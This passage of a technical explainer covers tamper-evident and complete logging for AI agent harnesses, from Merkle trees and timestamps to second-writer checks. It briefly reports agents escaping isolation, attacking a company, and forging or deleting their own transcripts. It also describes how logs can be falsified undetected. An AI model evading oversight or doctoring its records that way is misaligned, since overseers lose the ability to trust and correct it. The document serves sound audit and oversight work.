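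Nitro's designers ran the comparison themselves, and the stress tests are deliberately extreme. The harness in the refund example needs far less speed, since it writes two entries per tool call and a call takes about a second. Nitro is more relevant to the operating system's record of the same machine, which might show that a script moved money without going through the harness.

### Merkle trees for a log writer nobody trusts

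Schemes with changing keys defend an honest owner against an intruder, but they do not help a customer who suspects the shop itself. If the shop runs both the harness and the "trusted" machine, it has *A*₀ and can rewrite every entry with valid tags.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the log writer is untrusted. After each new entry, the writer must publish a signed hash that commits it to the whole log so far. Anyone who keeps one of these commitments can later demand proof that the log still matches it.

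A hash chain can provide such proofs, but only slowly. To check that the refund for order 1042 belongs to a chain with a given final hash, the customer would need something for every later entry. A Merkle tree shortens this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs in pairs, and so on up to a single root. Here is the tree for the four refunds. For simplicity, the lowest row contains the amounts themselves, and each number above is 7 times its left child plus its right child, again reduced by 97 as often as possible:

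```text
            41
          /    \
        21      88
       /  \    /  \
     25   40  15   80
```

In a real tree, the lowest row contains hashes of the full entries. Crosby and Wallach put a 0 in front of an entry before hashing it and a 1 in front of a pair of hashes, so that a dishonest writer cannot pass off a pair as an entry.

**An inclusion proof** shows that one entry is in the log. Suppose the customer has the signed root, 41. The shop sends the entry for 40 euros and two values from the tree, 25 and 88. The customer calculates 7 × 25 + 40 = 215, which leaves a remainder of 21, and then 7 × 21 + 88 = 235, which leaves 41, matching the root. If the shop had changed the entry to 400 euros, the same calculation would give 39.

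An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the log adds only one level. A log of a million entries has 20 levels, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so a proof contains about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Crosby and Wallach report that their prototype produced a proof of about 3 kilobytes for a random entry in a log of 80 million. A hash chain would need 40 million hashes on average, or 800 megabytes.

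**A consistency proof** shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose the customer noted the root after the second refund, when it was 21, and an auditor has the current root, 41. The shop sends 88, and anyone can check that 7 × 21 + 88 leaves a remainder of 41. This shows that the first two entries are unchanged, even though the auditor has seen neither.

This case is unusually simple because the first two entries fill exactly half the tree. Crosby and Wallach give the example of a log that grows from three entries to seven. The proof has five hashes: one for the first and second entries together, one for the third, one for the fourth, one for the fifth and sixth together, and one for the seventh. The auditor computes the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all five.

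A Merkle tree can also make search results verifiable. Each node can include the largest refund beneath it, and the hashes cover these figures too. In the example, the largest refund is 40 euros on the left and 80 on the right. An auditor looking for refunds above 100 euros can skip both halves, and in a larger log the shop would have to send only the branches that contain such refunds. If the shop tried to hide one by entering a lower maximum, an audit of that part of the tree would reveal it. The method covers only refunds that somebody recorded.

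Speed is not an obstacle, since the prototype handled 1,750 entries per second on a single processor core in 2009, or 10,500 if another machine made the signatures.

In practice, these schemes work only if people keep the commitments and check the log against them. Crosby and Wallach require clients to pass each commitment to auditors immediately, and at least one auditor must be honest. If the shop knows that nobody will check a particular root, it can change the entries it covers without being caught. Few customers will verify a Merkle proof when only 40 euros are at stake, so an accounting firm or a payment company would probably have to do it.

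### The Flight Recorder's tests

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined a hash chain with Merkle trees in the Agent Flight Recorder. Every 100 entries form a batch with its own tree, and the recorder links the batches by hashing each tree's root *M*ₜ together with the previous batch's value:

*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

In the full version, the recorder also publishes *R*ₜ on a public blockchain as an anchor.

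If the number of entries in a batch is not a power of two, the program fills the gap in the Merkle tree by repeating the last entry. A batch of three entries then has the same root as a batch of four in which the last entry appears twice, so a verifier cannot tell from the root alone whether the log recorded one refund or two. Checking the entries' sequence numbers would expose the repetition.

Recording an entry adds little delay. In the full version, it took a median of 47.6 microseconds. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe all 47.6 microseconds as added time, but the increase over plain JSON logging is about 27 microseconds. The slowest 1% of entries took around 30 milliseconds or more, because every hundredth entry closes a batch and prepares a signed blockchain transaction. With the Merkle tree but no blockchain anchor, the slowest 1% took about 4 milliseconds or more. Even a 30-millisecond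 delay would hardly matter for a refund that takes most of a second.

To test detection, the researchers generated an artificial log of 10,000 events. At ten positions, including the last two, they edited an entry, deleted it, or swapped it with a neighbour. They also tested forks, in which the log's owner keeps two versions with the same beginning and shows them to different people.

| Attack | Plain JSON | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and anchors |
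|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The chain scored 90% because it missed one position out of ten, the final entry. The Flight Recorder stores each entry's hash in the entry that follows, so nothing covers the last one until another event arrives. Testing all 10,000 positions would have raised the score to 99.99%. But an intruder who has just made a fraudulent refund would most want to change the final entry, so neither percentage is a good measure of the risk.

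More importantly, the results imply that the simulated attacker left the later hashes alone after changing an entry. An attacker who recomputed them, like the employee with the toy chain, would have defeated the plain hash chain at all ten positions. For Merkle trees, the verifier compared each entry with the hash that the recorder had stored when it closed the batch, so the attacker must have left those stored hashes intact for detection to reach 100%. An intruder with full control of the machine could rebuild the trees and the links between batches. Without an outside copy, detection of such an intruder would fall to zero in both columns.

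Bindschaedler and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They say that their detection rates hold only if the evidence they assume is available, and that detecting whether the end of a log was cut off after a break-in requires copies on another machine. Readers could still easily mistake the high percentages in the two middle columns for protection against a competent attacker.

Forks are harder to detect because neither version contains an error. The shop could show the customer a log with a refund of 40 euros and its accountant one with 400, each with correct hashes throughout. The Flight Recorder detected all ten forks, but only by comparing the second version with the anchored roots of the first. A customer and an accountant who compared their roots would also detect the fork, without a blockchain, but they would first have to know about each other.

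## Copies the operator cannot rewrite: external storage and trusted time

To catch the employee who rewrote the refund chain, an auditor needs an anchor, a record of the chain's length and final hash kept where the employee cannot reach it. A notebook line reading "4 entries, final hash 50" is enough. If the log has since grown to six entries, the auditor recomputes the chain over the first four and compares the result with 50.

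*BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genetic material, recommends keeping the number of entries as well as the hash, because a shortened chain still verifies. According to the paper, the system's current release has no outside anchor. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, concedes that a gateway needs an outside anchor to protect against privileged users, even if it keeps its log on a machine for which the agent has no credentials.

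An anchor cannot replace a copy. If an intruder deletes the log, the anchor shows only that a log existed.

### A separate log server

The simplest outside copy is one kept on another machine. The harness sends each entry over the network as soon as it writes it, so an intruder who takes over the harness a second later can edit the local file but not the copy. This works only if the harness's credentials for the log server allow it to add entries and nothing else.

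The intruder may be the agent itself. In 2026, OpenAI models in internal cybersecurity tests escaped their isolation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Brömme's *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) cites an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which found that agents had tried to forge, edit or delete parts of the transcripts. The investigators also reported limited demonstrations of successfully faked tool calls.

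Whoever administers the log server can still change the copy, and in a small company that is probably the person who runs the harness. Brömme points out that an append-only log does not remove the need to trust the operator if the operator also controls the log. The operator also decides which entries to send. Many companies forward only warnings and errors to save money, which leaves out routine events such as successful refunds.

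### Write-once storage and the word "immutable"

Write-once storage prevents anyone from overwriting or deleting a file until a set date. A common example is Object Lock, a feature of the storage service S3 from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can delete locked files. The AWS web console sends the necessary override by default, so an ordinary deletion by these users succeeds. In compliance mode, nobody can delete the file or shorten the lock, not even the account's root user. The only way to delete the file early is to delete the entire AWS account.

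S3 Object Lock protects individual versions of a file. Suppose the harness uploads `refunds-2026-11-12.json`, and an employee later uploads another file with the same name, in which the refund is 400 euros. S3 keeps the original locked and stores the second file as a new version, but a script that fetches the file by name gets the new version. An ordinary delete request also appears to succeed, because S3 adds a marker that hides the file. An auditor therefore has to list all the versions and check when each one was uploaded.

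Locks also expire. A 90-day lock on the log of 12 November ends on 10 February, so it no longer protects the log if a dispute arises in March. A legal hold has no end date, but anyone with the right permission can remove it.

Such storage prevents changes to entries after they arrive, for as long as the lock lasts, but it has no effect on what the shop chooses to send. Vendors and security guides often call it "immutable", and OWASP's threat catalogue asks for immutable logs. Harnesses also tend to collect entries in a local file and upload it periodically, and anyone with access to the machine can edit that file before the upload.

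The shop can make the lock much stronger by putting the storage in an account that belongs to its accounting firm. The shop's staff then cannot delete the account, and the accounting firm has no obvious reason to falsify refunds.

### Hourly digests from a cloud provider

AWS CloudTrail logs requests to services in a customer's account. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, CloudTrail hashes every log file it delivers and, every hour, signs a list of these hashes called the digest file. AWS holds the private key, so a customer's administrator who edits a log file cannot sign a new digest to match. CloudTrail wouldn't normally record a refund made through an outside payment system, but a tool-call log could copy its design.

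AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* explains how the digests form their own hash chain. CloudTrail delivers a digest even for an hour with no activity, so an auditor can distinguish a quiet hour from one whose records have disappeared.

The customer still has considerable control. CloudTrail puts the digests in the customer's own storage, where an administrator may be able to delete them along with the logs. The missing hours would be noticeable, but wrong storage permissions or a fault at AWS can also cause missing digests. The customer can also switch validation off. In an example from AWS, doing so from noon on 2 January to noon on 10 January leaves eight days of log files that no digest covers. Even with validation on, somebody has to run the verification to check the logs.

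AWS holds the signing key, so it could sign a false digest. That hardly matters in a dispute over a 40-euro refund, but Bindschaedler and colleagues rightly note that the arrangement fails if AWS is a party to the dispute.

### Transparency logs

A transparency log is a public, append-only Merkle tree run by an outside organisation. Browser makers rely on such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates. The shop would submit the latest hash of its refund log and receive a proof that the public log includes that hash.

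The public log's operator could show different versions to different people. Some logs therefore have witnesses, independent parties who sign a new root only after checking that it extends the previous one. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a log of this kind for encrypted receipts of agents' actions. As long as enough witnesses are honest, neither the shop nor the log's operator can remove an old submission unnoticed. But the shop can still submit nothing, or submit the hash of a log from which it has already removed a refund.

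### A timestamp is a claim

Copies and anchors protect the content and order of entries, but they do not ensure that the recorded times are correct. The harness took the timestamp `2026-11-12T14:03:27.104Z` in the refund entry from its own clock. Hashing the entry prevents later changes to the timestamp, but if the clock was wrong, the timestamp is still wrong.

Computer clocks drift, often by a second or more per day if nothing corrects them. Suppose the harness's clock is three seconds fast. The harness records the call at 14:03:27.1, while the payment system, whose clock is right, books the refund at 14:03:24.6. In the records, the refund comes two and a half seconds before the agent requested it. Regular synchronisation with a time server usually prevents this, but a correction can set the clock back and give a later entry an earlier time.

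Software that checks timestamps usually has to allow for such errors. Kodathala's gateway accepts a signed message if its timestamp falls within a 300-second window. The window is sensible for blocking old messages that an attacker resends, but it means a valid timestamp can be minutes off.

Recording times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) avoids confusion over time zones. The `Z` at the end of the refund's timestamp stands for UTC, so the refund at 14:03 happened at 15:03 in Berlin. German clocks went back an hour on 25 October 2026, so 02:30 occurred twice that night, and someone reading a log in local time can't tell which 02:30 an entry refers to. UTC has no summer time, so no hour repeats.

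Sequence numbers give the order of entries without a clock, and a gap in them can reveal a missing entry. However, they show the order in which the writer recorded events, which may differ from the order in which they happened. This matters when a model requests several tool calls at once. Suppose the agent asks for `get_order` and `refund` in the same reply, and the harness runs both together. If the result of `get_order` comes back first, a reader could easily conclude that the agent checked the order before paying, when in fact the harness sent the refund without waiting for the check.

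The Flight Recorder uses a single writer to number all entries, and can tag calls from the same group. About 15% of events were concurrent in the artificial workload that Bindschaedler and colleagues used for their tests. Anchoring entries on a blockchain does not settle their order, which Brömme warns can depend on fees, batching and network delays. Brömme recommends that a gateway number the events before anchoring them.

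### Linked timestamps

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, asked how anyone could trust the date of a digital file. Inventors used to write dated entries in a notebook whose numbered, sewn-in pages would show signs of tampering, and sometimes had a notary stamp it. A digital file has no such pages. The inventor could deposit a copy of the file with a time-stamping service, but the service could read it, lose it, or help the inventor lie about the date.

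Sending only a hash solves the privacy problem. If the service returns a signed certificate with the hash and the time, it doesn't have to store anything either. To prevent collusion, Haber and Stornetta linked the certificates. For request number *n*, the service signs

*C*ₙ = (*n*, *t*ₙ, *id*ₙ, *y*ₙ, *L*ₙ), where *L*ₙ = (*t*ₙ₋₁, *id*ₙ₋₁, *y*ₙ₋₁, H(*L*ₙ₋₁))

Here *t*ₙ is the time, *id*ₙ identifies the client, *y*ₙ is the hash of the client's document, and *L*ₙ contains the details of the previous request. The service later also sends the client the identity of the client that made request *n* + 1.

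Suppose the service issued certificates 500 and 501 on 12 November, and the shop bribes it on 20 November to insert a hash between them. This fails because client 501 has held its certificate for eight days, and that certificate contains the details of request 500, not the shop's. Postdating a document also fails, because the certificate would have to contain hashes that other clients have not sent yet. A suspicious challenger can contact client 501, then client 502, and so on. The only remaining attack is to invent a chain of clients so long that the challenger gives up.

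This scheme depends on clients keeping their certificates and answering questions years later. Haber and Stornetta made this easier with a variant that links each request to the next *k* requests, so that any one of several clients can confirm it. They also described a scheme without a central service, in which a random-looking calculation on the document's hash picks the *k* users who must sign it along with the time. A cheat would need to find a document whose hash selects only accomplices. If a fraction *ε* of all users would cheat, this takes about (1/*ε*)ᵏ attempts. Even if 90% of users are dishonest, getting 500 dishonest signatures would take around 10²³ attempts.

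Neither scheme reveals when a document was created. If time can pass between creation and stamping, a stamp shows only that nobody has backdated the document to before the stamp. Haber and Stornetta saw an exception where stamping is part of the event itself, as when a telephone exchange must include data from the previous call before it can process the next.

The shop could similarly have the harness copy the newest root of a public transparency log into the refund entry. Nobody could have predicted that root, so the entry cannot be older than it. The next anchor then shows that the entry is no newer than the anchor.

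### The RFC 3161 token

Most timestamping today uses a simpler protocol, which Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) set out in *RFC 3161*. It relies on a timestamping authority, an outside organisation with a trustworthy clock, and works like this:

1. The shop's software hashes the latest record in its log and sends the hash to the authority, along with a random number.
2. The authority adds the UTC time and a unique serial number, signs everything, and returns the result, called a token.
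3. The shop's software checks the signature, the hash and the random number. The random number prevents an attacker from passing off an old token as a fresh one.

The authority never sees the log. It may check only the length of the hash, and the token does not name the shop.

The token proves that the record existed no later than the time in the token, but not when the refund happened. A token from midnight is consistent with a refund at 14:03, at 09:00 or the week before.

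A token may also include the accuracy of its time. If two tokens are each accurate to within one second and their times are 1.5 seconds apart, the possible errors add up to two seconds, so nobody can be sure which came first. An authority can set a flag to guarantee the order of its own tokens, but this does not help with tokens from different authorities.

Unlike Haber and Stornetta's certificates, RFC 3161 tokens are not linked to one another, so the authority, or a thief with its key, can issue a backdated one. Adams and colleagues conclude that after a theft nobody can trust any token from that key. They suggest using two authorities, or checking tokens against the authority's records. Because every key eventually becomes too weak or expires, they also recommend stamping old tokens again with a newer key.

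The shop itself could abuse the protocol by obtaining tokens for two versions of its log on the same night, one showing a refund of 40 euros and the other a refund of 400. Both tokens would be valid, so the shop could later produce whichever version suited it. It can't do this if it has to send each token to its accounting firm straight away.

*Mandato* (2026) applies the protocol to agents. It groups log records into Merkle trees and has the roots stamped. If the provider is "qualified" under the EU's eIDAS regulation, the law presumes the integrity of the stamped data. This helps a European shop, because a customer who disputes the log would have to overcome that presumption. The paper goes too far in claiming that an auditor can also verify completeness without trusting the operator, unless completeness means only that no stamped record has gone missing.

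### A backdated refund

Suppose the shop had to refund order 1042 by 14 November and forgot. On 20 November an employee adds an entry dated 12 November, 14:03:27, to make it look as though the agent paid on time. The log is a hash chain, and the shop obtains a token for its latest hash at the end of each day.

| What the employee does | What an auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Inserts the entry among those of 12 November and recomputes the later hashes | The log no longer matches the eight tokens from 12 to 19 November |
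| Does the same and obtains a new token | The new token matches, but its date is 20 November |
| Adds the entry at the end with the old date | All tokens match, but the log that the shop stamped on 19 November does not contain the entry |

The entry at the end is suspicious but does not prove fraud, because the log would look the same if the harness had lost its connection for eight days and delivered its entries late. CloudTrail digests can also arrive late, and the oldest event in a late digest can be earlier than the period the digest covers. A log should therefore store both the harness's time for each event and the log server's time for the entry's arrival. If the two times are eight days apart, the auditor should look up the refund in the payment system's ledger.

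An employee can get around these controls by forging an entry before the next timestamp token is issued. At 23:00 on 12 November, someone could add an entry dated 14:03 that day, and the token issued an hour later would cover it like any other. The controls also don't catch false entries that the harness writes on time. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding agent's harness omit or invent model output in its own log, and the hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

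### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time between the writing of an entry and the first anchor that covers it. During this time, an intruder can change the entry and no anchor will reveal it. If the harness writes *r* entries per second and anchors after every *N* entries, the longest window is

*W* = *N* / *r* + *d*

where *d* is the time the anchor itself takes to become final. With one event per second, an anchor after every 100 events and no delay, the window is 100 seconds. An average entry waits about half as long.

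The shop is much quieter. If it makes 30 refunds a day and writes two entries for each, it needs 40 hours to reach 100 entries. A rule that counts only entries would leave the refund exposed for that long, so the shop should also set a time limit, such as one hour.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a safety system for robots controlled by language models, suggests anchoring the log after every privileged action when the risk is high, and once per mission in a low-risk simulation. Brömme recommends anchoring approvals and external actions immediately and leaving routine messages for the next batch. Under Brömme's rule, the shop would anchor a refund immediately.

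Operators can also lengthen the window for rewriting entries by deliberately delaying an anchor. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the agent continues to act without anchors if the anchoring service is unavailable. Someone outside the operator's organization therefore has to notice when an anchor is late, which is easier if the operator sends one every hour regardless of activity.

A separate log server usually leaves a far shorter window for tampering before an entry is copied, since the entry arrives within a fraction of a second. But the server's administrator can change the copy, so it makes sense to use both.

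### What anchoring on a blockchain costs

A public blockchain is a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain, so no single company can rewrite it. The Flight Recorder makes one transaction on it, called an anchor, for each batch of entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 100 anchors on a test network and found that they used an average of 91,800 gas, Ethereum's unit of computing work. They assumed a gas price of 30 gwei (billionths of an ether) on Ethereum itself and 0.01 gwei on a secondary chain, which bundles transactions and settles them on Ethereum. They also assumed a price of $2,500 per ether, so each anchor on Ethereum itself would cost $6.89.

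These prices are out of date. *Building on Ethereum in 2026* (2026), a page on the Ethereum project's website, reports average prices near 0.5 gwei for April and describes 10 to 30 gwei as an old assumption. CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained* (2026) gives a median of 0.062 gwei for 26 November, when an ether cost $1,692. The last column of the table applies the November prices to the same 91,800 gas. All costs are for 100,000 events at one per second, or about 28 hours of activity.

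| Events per anchor | Exposure window | Secondary chain, projected | Ethereum, projected | Ethereum, November 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 | about $96 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 | about $10 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 | about $1 |

Even at April's prices, the $6,885 would have been about $108. Fees can rise again quickly, but cost is no longer a strong argument against using Ethereum directly. One anchor a day at the November price would cost the shop less than $4 a year.

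### Whether a blockchain is worth it

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare their method with four alternatives:

| Method | Whom or what to trust | What the parties must agree on beforehand | Who can check | Cost per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | The log's operator | Not applicable | The operator | None |
| Signed digest | The signing key | Whose keys to accept | Anyone with the public key | Negligible |
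| Transparency log | The public log's operator | Which log to use | Anyone with the proof | Low |
| Timestamping authority | The authority | Which authority to use | Anyone with its certificate | Low |
| Public blockchain | That the chain keeps running | Nothing | Anyone with the proof | Medium |

They conclude that only a blockchain lets strangers settle a dispute without having chosen a neutral party in advance. This is a real advantage, but the parties must still know which blockchain account belongs to the shop. Otherwise the shop could anchor two versions of its log from two accounts and later reveal only one. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require the operator to publish the account and the contract address. If that account then anchors two versions of the same batch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. The parties also need somewhere to store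 the entries and proofs, since the blockchain contains only hashes.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to timestamping authorities. A court can examine a token from a reputable authority even if the parties never agreed to use that authority, and a European court must give a qualified token extra weight. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test any of the alternatives, so their case for blockchains rests on analysis rather than a measured comparison.

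Blockchains also have practical drawbacks. Many secondary chains depend on a single computer to order transactions, and if it fails, anchors may have to wait or take a slower route through Ethereum. The shop would also have to protect another private key, keep some ether in an account, and explain the arrangement to a judge.

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They accept that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for two parties who agree on an auditor. A blockchain makes most sense when two companies' agents deal with each other and the companies trust no common intermediary.

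The refund for order 1042 does not need one. The shop can forward each entry immediately to locked storage in its accounting firm's account and have the latest hash timestamped every hour. It can also print that hash in the refund confirmation email, which gives the customer a free anchor from 12 November that the shop cannot take back.

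## Completeness: whether every action was recorded

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the harness wrote them. It is complete if it contains every event it was supposed to contain. Suppose the payment system sends the 40-euro refund for order 1042, but the harness crashes before writing an entry for it. When the harness restarts, the next refund takes the next place in the hash chain. Every link verifies and every anchor matches, but the refund for order 1042 isn't in the log.

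Let *A* be the set of actions an agent took in some period and *L* the set of actions in its log. The log is complete if it contains every action the agent took (*A* ⊆ *L*). The reverse, *L* ⊆ *A*, means that every recorded action happened, which auditors call occurrence. Financial auditors test the two separately because finding hidden sales requires different checks from finding invented ones.

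A log entry can also have too little detail to be useful to an investigator. *Auditable Agents* (2026) separates the action coverage rate, which measures whether relevant actions appear in the log at all, from record fidelity, which measures whether their entries have enough detail to reconstruct what happened. An entry for a refund without an order number counts towards coverage but has poor fidelity. Someone with only the log can judge fidelity by reading the entries. Coverage is harder to judge because it depends on how many relevant actions took place, which the log can't show.

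### The gap in Microsoft's Copilot records

According to Microsoft, the `AccessedResources` field in a Microsoft 365 Copilot audit record refers to every file, email or other resource Copilot accessed for the user's request. But in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio describes discovering in July 2025 that Copilot sometimes read a file without the file appearing in the audit log. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that the access produced an empty log entry, so the problem seems to have been an incomplete entry more than a missing one. Either way, a company could not tell from the log who had used Copilot to read the file.

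Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and pushed a fix to Copilot automatically, with the full release scheduled for 17 August. Five days later, Redmond (2025) confirmed in *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* that the records now include details of the SharePoint files Copilot reviewed. Microsoft told Korman that it had no plans to disclose the problem, so a customer who consults records from before the fix may take an empty field to mean that Copilot opened nothing.

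A related Microsoft product had a logging gap soon afterwards. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) found that Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents, did not log certain administrative actions from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. Some of those actions concerned the agents' logging.

### Why the shop's own log can't prove that nothing is missing

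Both gaps came to light because somebody knew what had happened and looked for it in the log. Zhao gives a short proof, in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, that an auditor without such outside knowledge can't do the same. Take the claim that every refund the shop's agent made in November was at most 100 euros. The proof rests on four premises:

1. The shop writes the agent's log. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that did not happen.
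2. Independent writers, such as a gateway that another company runs, are outside the shop's control and record accurately whatever passes through them.
3. The auditor applies a rule that reads the available records and returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable.
4. The rule is sound. It returns "supported" only if the claim is true and "contradicted" only if the claim is false.

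Now compare two possible histories of the same month, and suppose that the auditor has only the shop's log.

| | Refunds the agent made | Refunds in the log | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 | 25, 40 and 15 euros | 25, 40 and 15 euros | True |
| History 2 | 25, 40, 15 and 400 euros | 25, 40 and 15 euros | False |

The log is the same in both histories, so the rule must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in History 2 and "contradicted" in History 1, which leaves "undecidable". The same argument applies to any log in which all refunds are within the limit, because the shop could always have left a 400-euro refund out of it. A sound rule that uses only the shop's records can therefore never confirm the claim.

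Signatures, hash chains and outside anchors don't change this. The shop signs three entries and anchors three entries, and everything verifies in both histories.

The proof depends on the premise that a forbidden refund could have happened without changing any record outside the shop's control. If every refund has to pass through an independent gateway, that premise is false, because the 400 euros would appear in the gateway's log in History 2 but not in History 1. If a script can reach the payment system by another route, the premise and the proof hold again. Zhao presents the conditions as necessary but not sufficient. Even with a gateway, the auditor has to match every refund in the gateway's log and confirm that each one is within the limit.

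Disproving a claim takes much less evidence than proving it. A single authenticated record of a 400-euro refund contradicts the claim about November, even if half the other records are missing. The exception is when the disproof depends on something being absent, such as a refund having no approval. The auditor then also needs a complete record of approvals.

An independent record may not show who performed an action. In one of Zhao's constructed cases, an agent's signed log passes verification and contains three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway's log has four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the agent's log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao classes that email as "undecidable" until another record identifies the sender. The shop's agent should therefore have credentials for the payment system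 that no employee or script uses.

The proof follows almost immediately from the definition of "sound", which is strict because it allows no wrong verdicts. Real auditors accept a small risk of error, and Zhao does not consider sampling. An auditor who has examined the harness's code and past failures may reasonably believe that its log is complete, but that belief would be based on the examination, not the log. The proof also assumes, in the shop's favor, that the shop never invents entries. Without that assumption, confirmation would be harder.

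### What agent frameworks keep

Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks for *Hearsay*, their study of the logs that harnesses write. None of the frameworks provided an independent record, meaning one that an outsider can check without trusting the program that produced it. Three kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum, but the framework itself writes that log. The other thirteen kept nothing comparable.

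Language models did this audit. One read each framework's source code and had to quote the file and line behind every verdict. A model from another company judged the frameworks again and agreed on fifteen, giving partial credit on the sixteenth. The researchers made no claims about the other properties the audit covered, because two people who rechecked a sample agreed with the model in 26 of 33 cases, one short of the 80% the researchers had required in advance. That sample did not include the property they did report. Still, the first model reached the same verdict on all sixteen frameworks, so a few mistakes would not change the overall finding. The result describes the frameworks as published, and a company can put its own gateway in front of them.

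The 28 runs mentioned earlier, in which a false log passed its own hash chain, used the coding agent aider. The modified harness omitted the model's reply from the log in 14 runs and added a sentence the model didn't produce in the other 14. The chain was certain to verify, so the test mainly serves to demonstrate that a "tamper-evident" log can be false to people who expect it to be true.

SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, left content out of its logs even though nobody had tampered with them. It accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the whole reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same when it rejects a call's argument. In one set of tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, this left gaps in the logs of 19 of 28 runs. The logs look orderly, and the researchers noticed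 the gaps only because they had kept a separate record outside the harness.

The refused calls never ran, so no action in the outside world is missing from these logs. That is reassuring for the shop's accountant, because a refused refund costs nothing, but the missing requests can matter a great deal to an investigator. If the agent asked for a refund of 4,000 euros, was refused and then asked for 40, the first request could be the best evidence that somebody had manipulated the agent. A harness should log the calls it refuses, along with the reason.

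It is less clear how common such gaps are elsewhere. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses with their outside record and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

### Whether a careful reader would notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether someone who reads a log closely can spot a missing or invented entry. They copied 115 logs of programming tasks and removed, rewrote or added one entry in each copy. Three language models and a group of volunteers then judged the original and altered logs separately.

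| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Unaltered logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Sonnet 5 was the best of these readers. It detected about half of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest ones. Gemini detected 85% of the altered logs but also flagged two in five honest ones. Even a 5% false alarm rate is high if alterations are rare. If 100 of 10,000 logs were altered, a reader with Sonnet 5's rates would flag 49 of them and 495 of the 9,900 honest logs, so only about one warning in eleven would be right.

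To make the alterations hard to spot, the researchers corrected their method five times, until a strong model that saw both versions side by side could not tell which was altered. The same readers would catch a less careful forger more often.

Omissions were harder still to detect. Dai and colleagues gave two of the models the falsified aider logs and asked whether each was a faithful account. Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest ones. Better models will probably catch more rewrites and inventions, which can contradict the text around them. When an omission leaves no contradiction, Zhao's proof applies to any reader, because an honest history could have produced the same log.

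These models correctly named the programming fault that the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs when given the logs, compared with at most 17% when given only the finished code. They also labelled too many of their quotations as corroborated by something other than the agent's own words, overstating the share by 18 to 55 percentage points. A confident and correct answer from a model that has read a log is therefore poor evidence that the log is complete.

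### A second writer

A second writer is a component outside the harness's control that keeps its own record of the same actions. Dai and colleagues placed second writers at two boundaries that a harness has to cross to do anything, one with the model and one with the environment. A proxy logged every request to the model and every reply, and another program logged every process that started and every file that changed. Both wrote to a hash-chained ledger with outside timestamps, which the harness had no permission to write to.

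A script then compared the ledger with the harness's log. A message found only in the ledger was omitted from the log, and a message found only in the log was either invented or rewritten from a real one. The script needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines for each log format to split the file into comparable pieces. It also needs a list of exemptions for text that a harness may legitimately write on its own.

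The shop could do the same with less effort because the payment system already keeps a ledger. If the harness sends its correlation identifier with every refund, an auditor can match the two records line by line.

| Harness log | Payment ledger | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| rf-5c1e90, 40 euros | rf-5c1e90, 40 euros | The records agree |
| No entry | rf-77a2d1, 400 euros | The harness lost or hid an entry, or somebody made the refund by another route |
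| rf-09be34, 15 euros | No entry | The refund failed, the payment system has not booked it yet, or the harness invented it |
| rf-c410f8, 40 euros | rf-c410f8, 400 euros | Somebody changed the log, or the server between the two sent a different amount |

A mismatch is only a reason to investigate, since most of these rows have an innocent explanation. The comparison should run after the payment system has booked everything from the period. Otherwise each refund from just before midnight will raise a false alarm.

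### How well the comparison worked

The most convincing test used 84 new runs with GPT-5.5, and Dai and colleagues fixed all their rules before the runs began. They altered 66 of the resulting logs, and the comparison found 64 of the alterations: 29 of 30 omissions, 16 of 17 rewrites and all 19 inventions. The reverse check, which looks for log entries missing from the ledger, flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. The omission check correctly flagged 15 of them, because SWE-agent had dropped calls from those logs.

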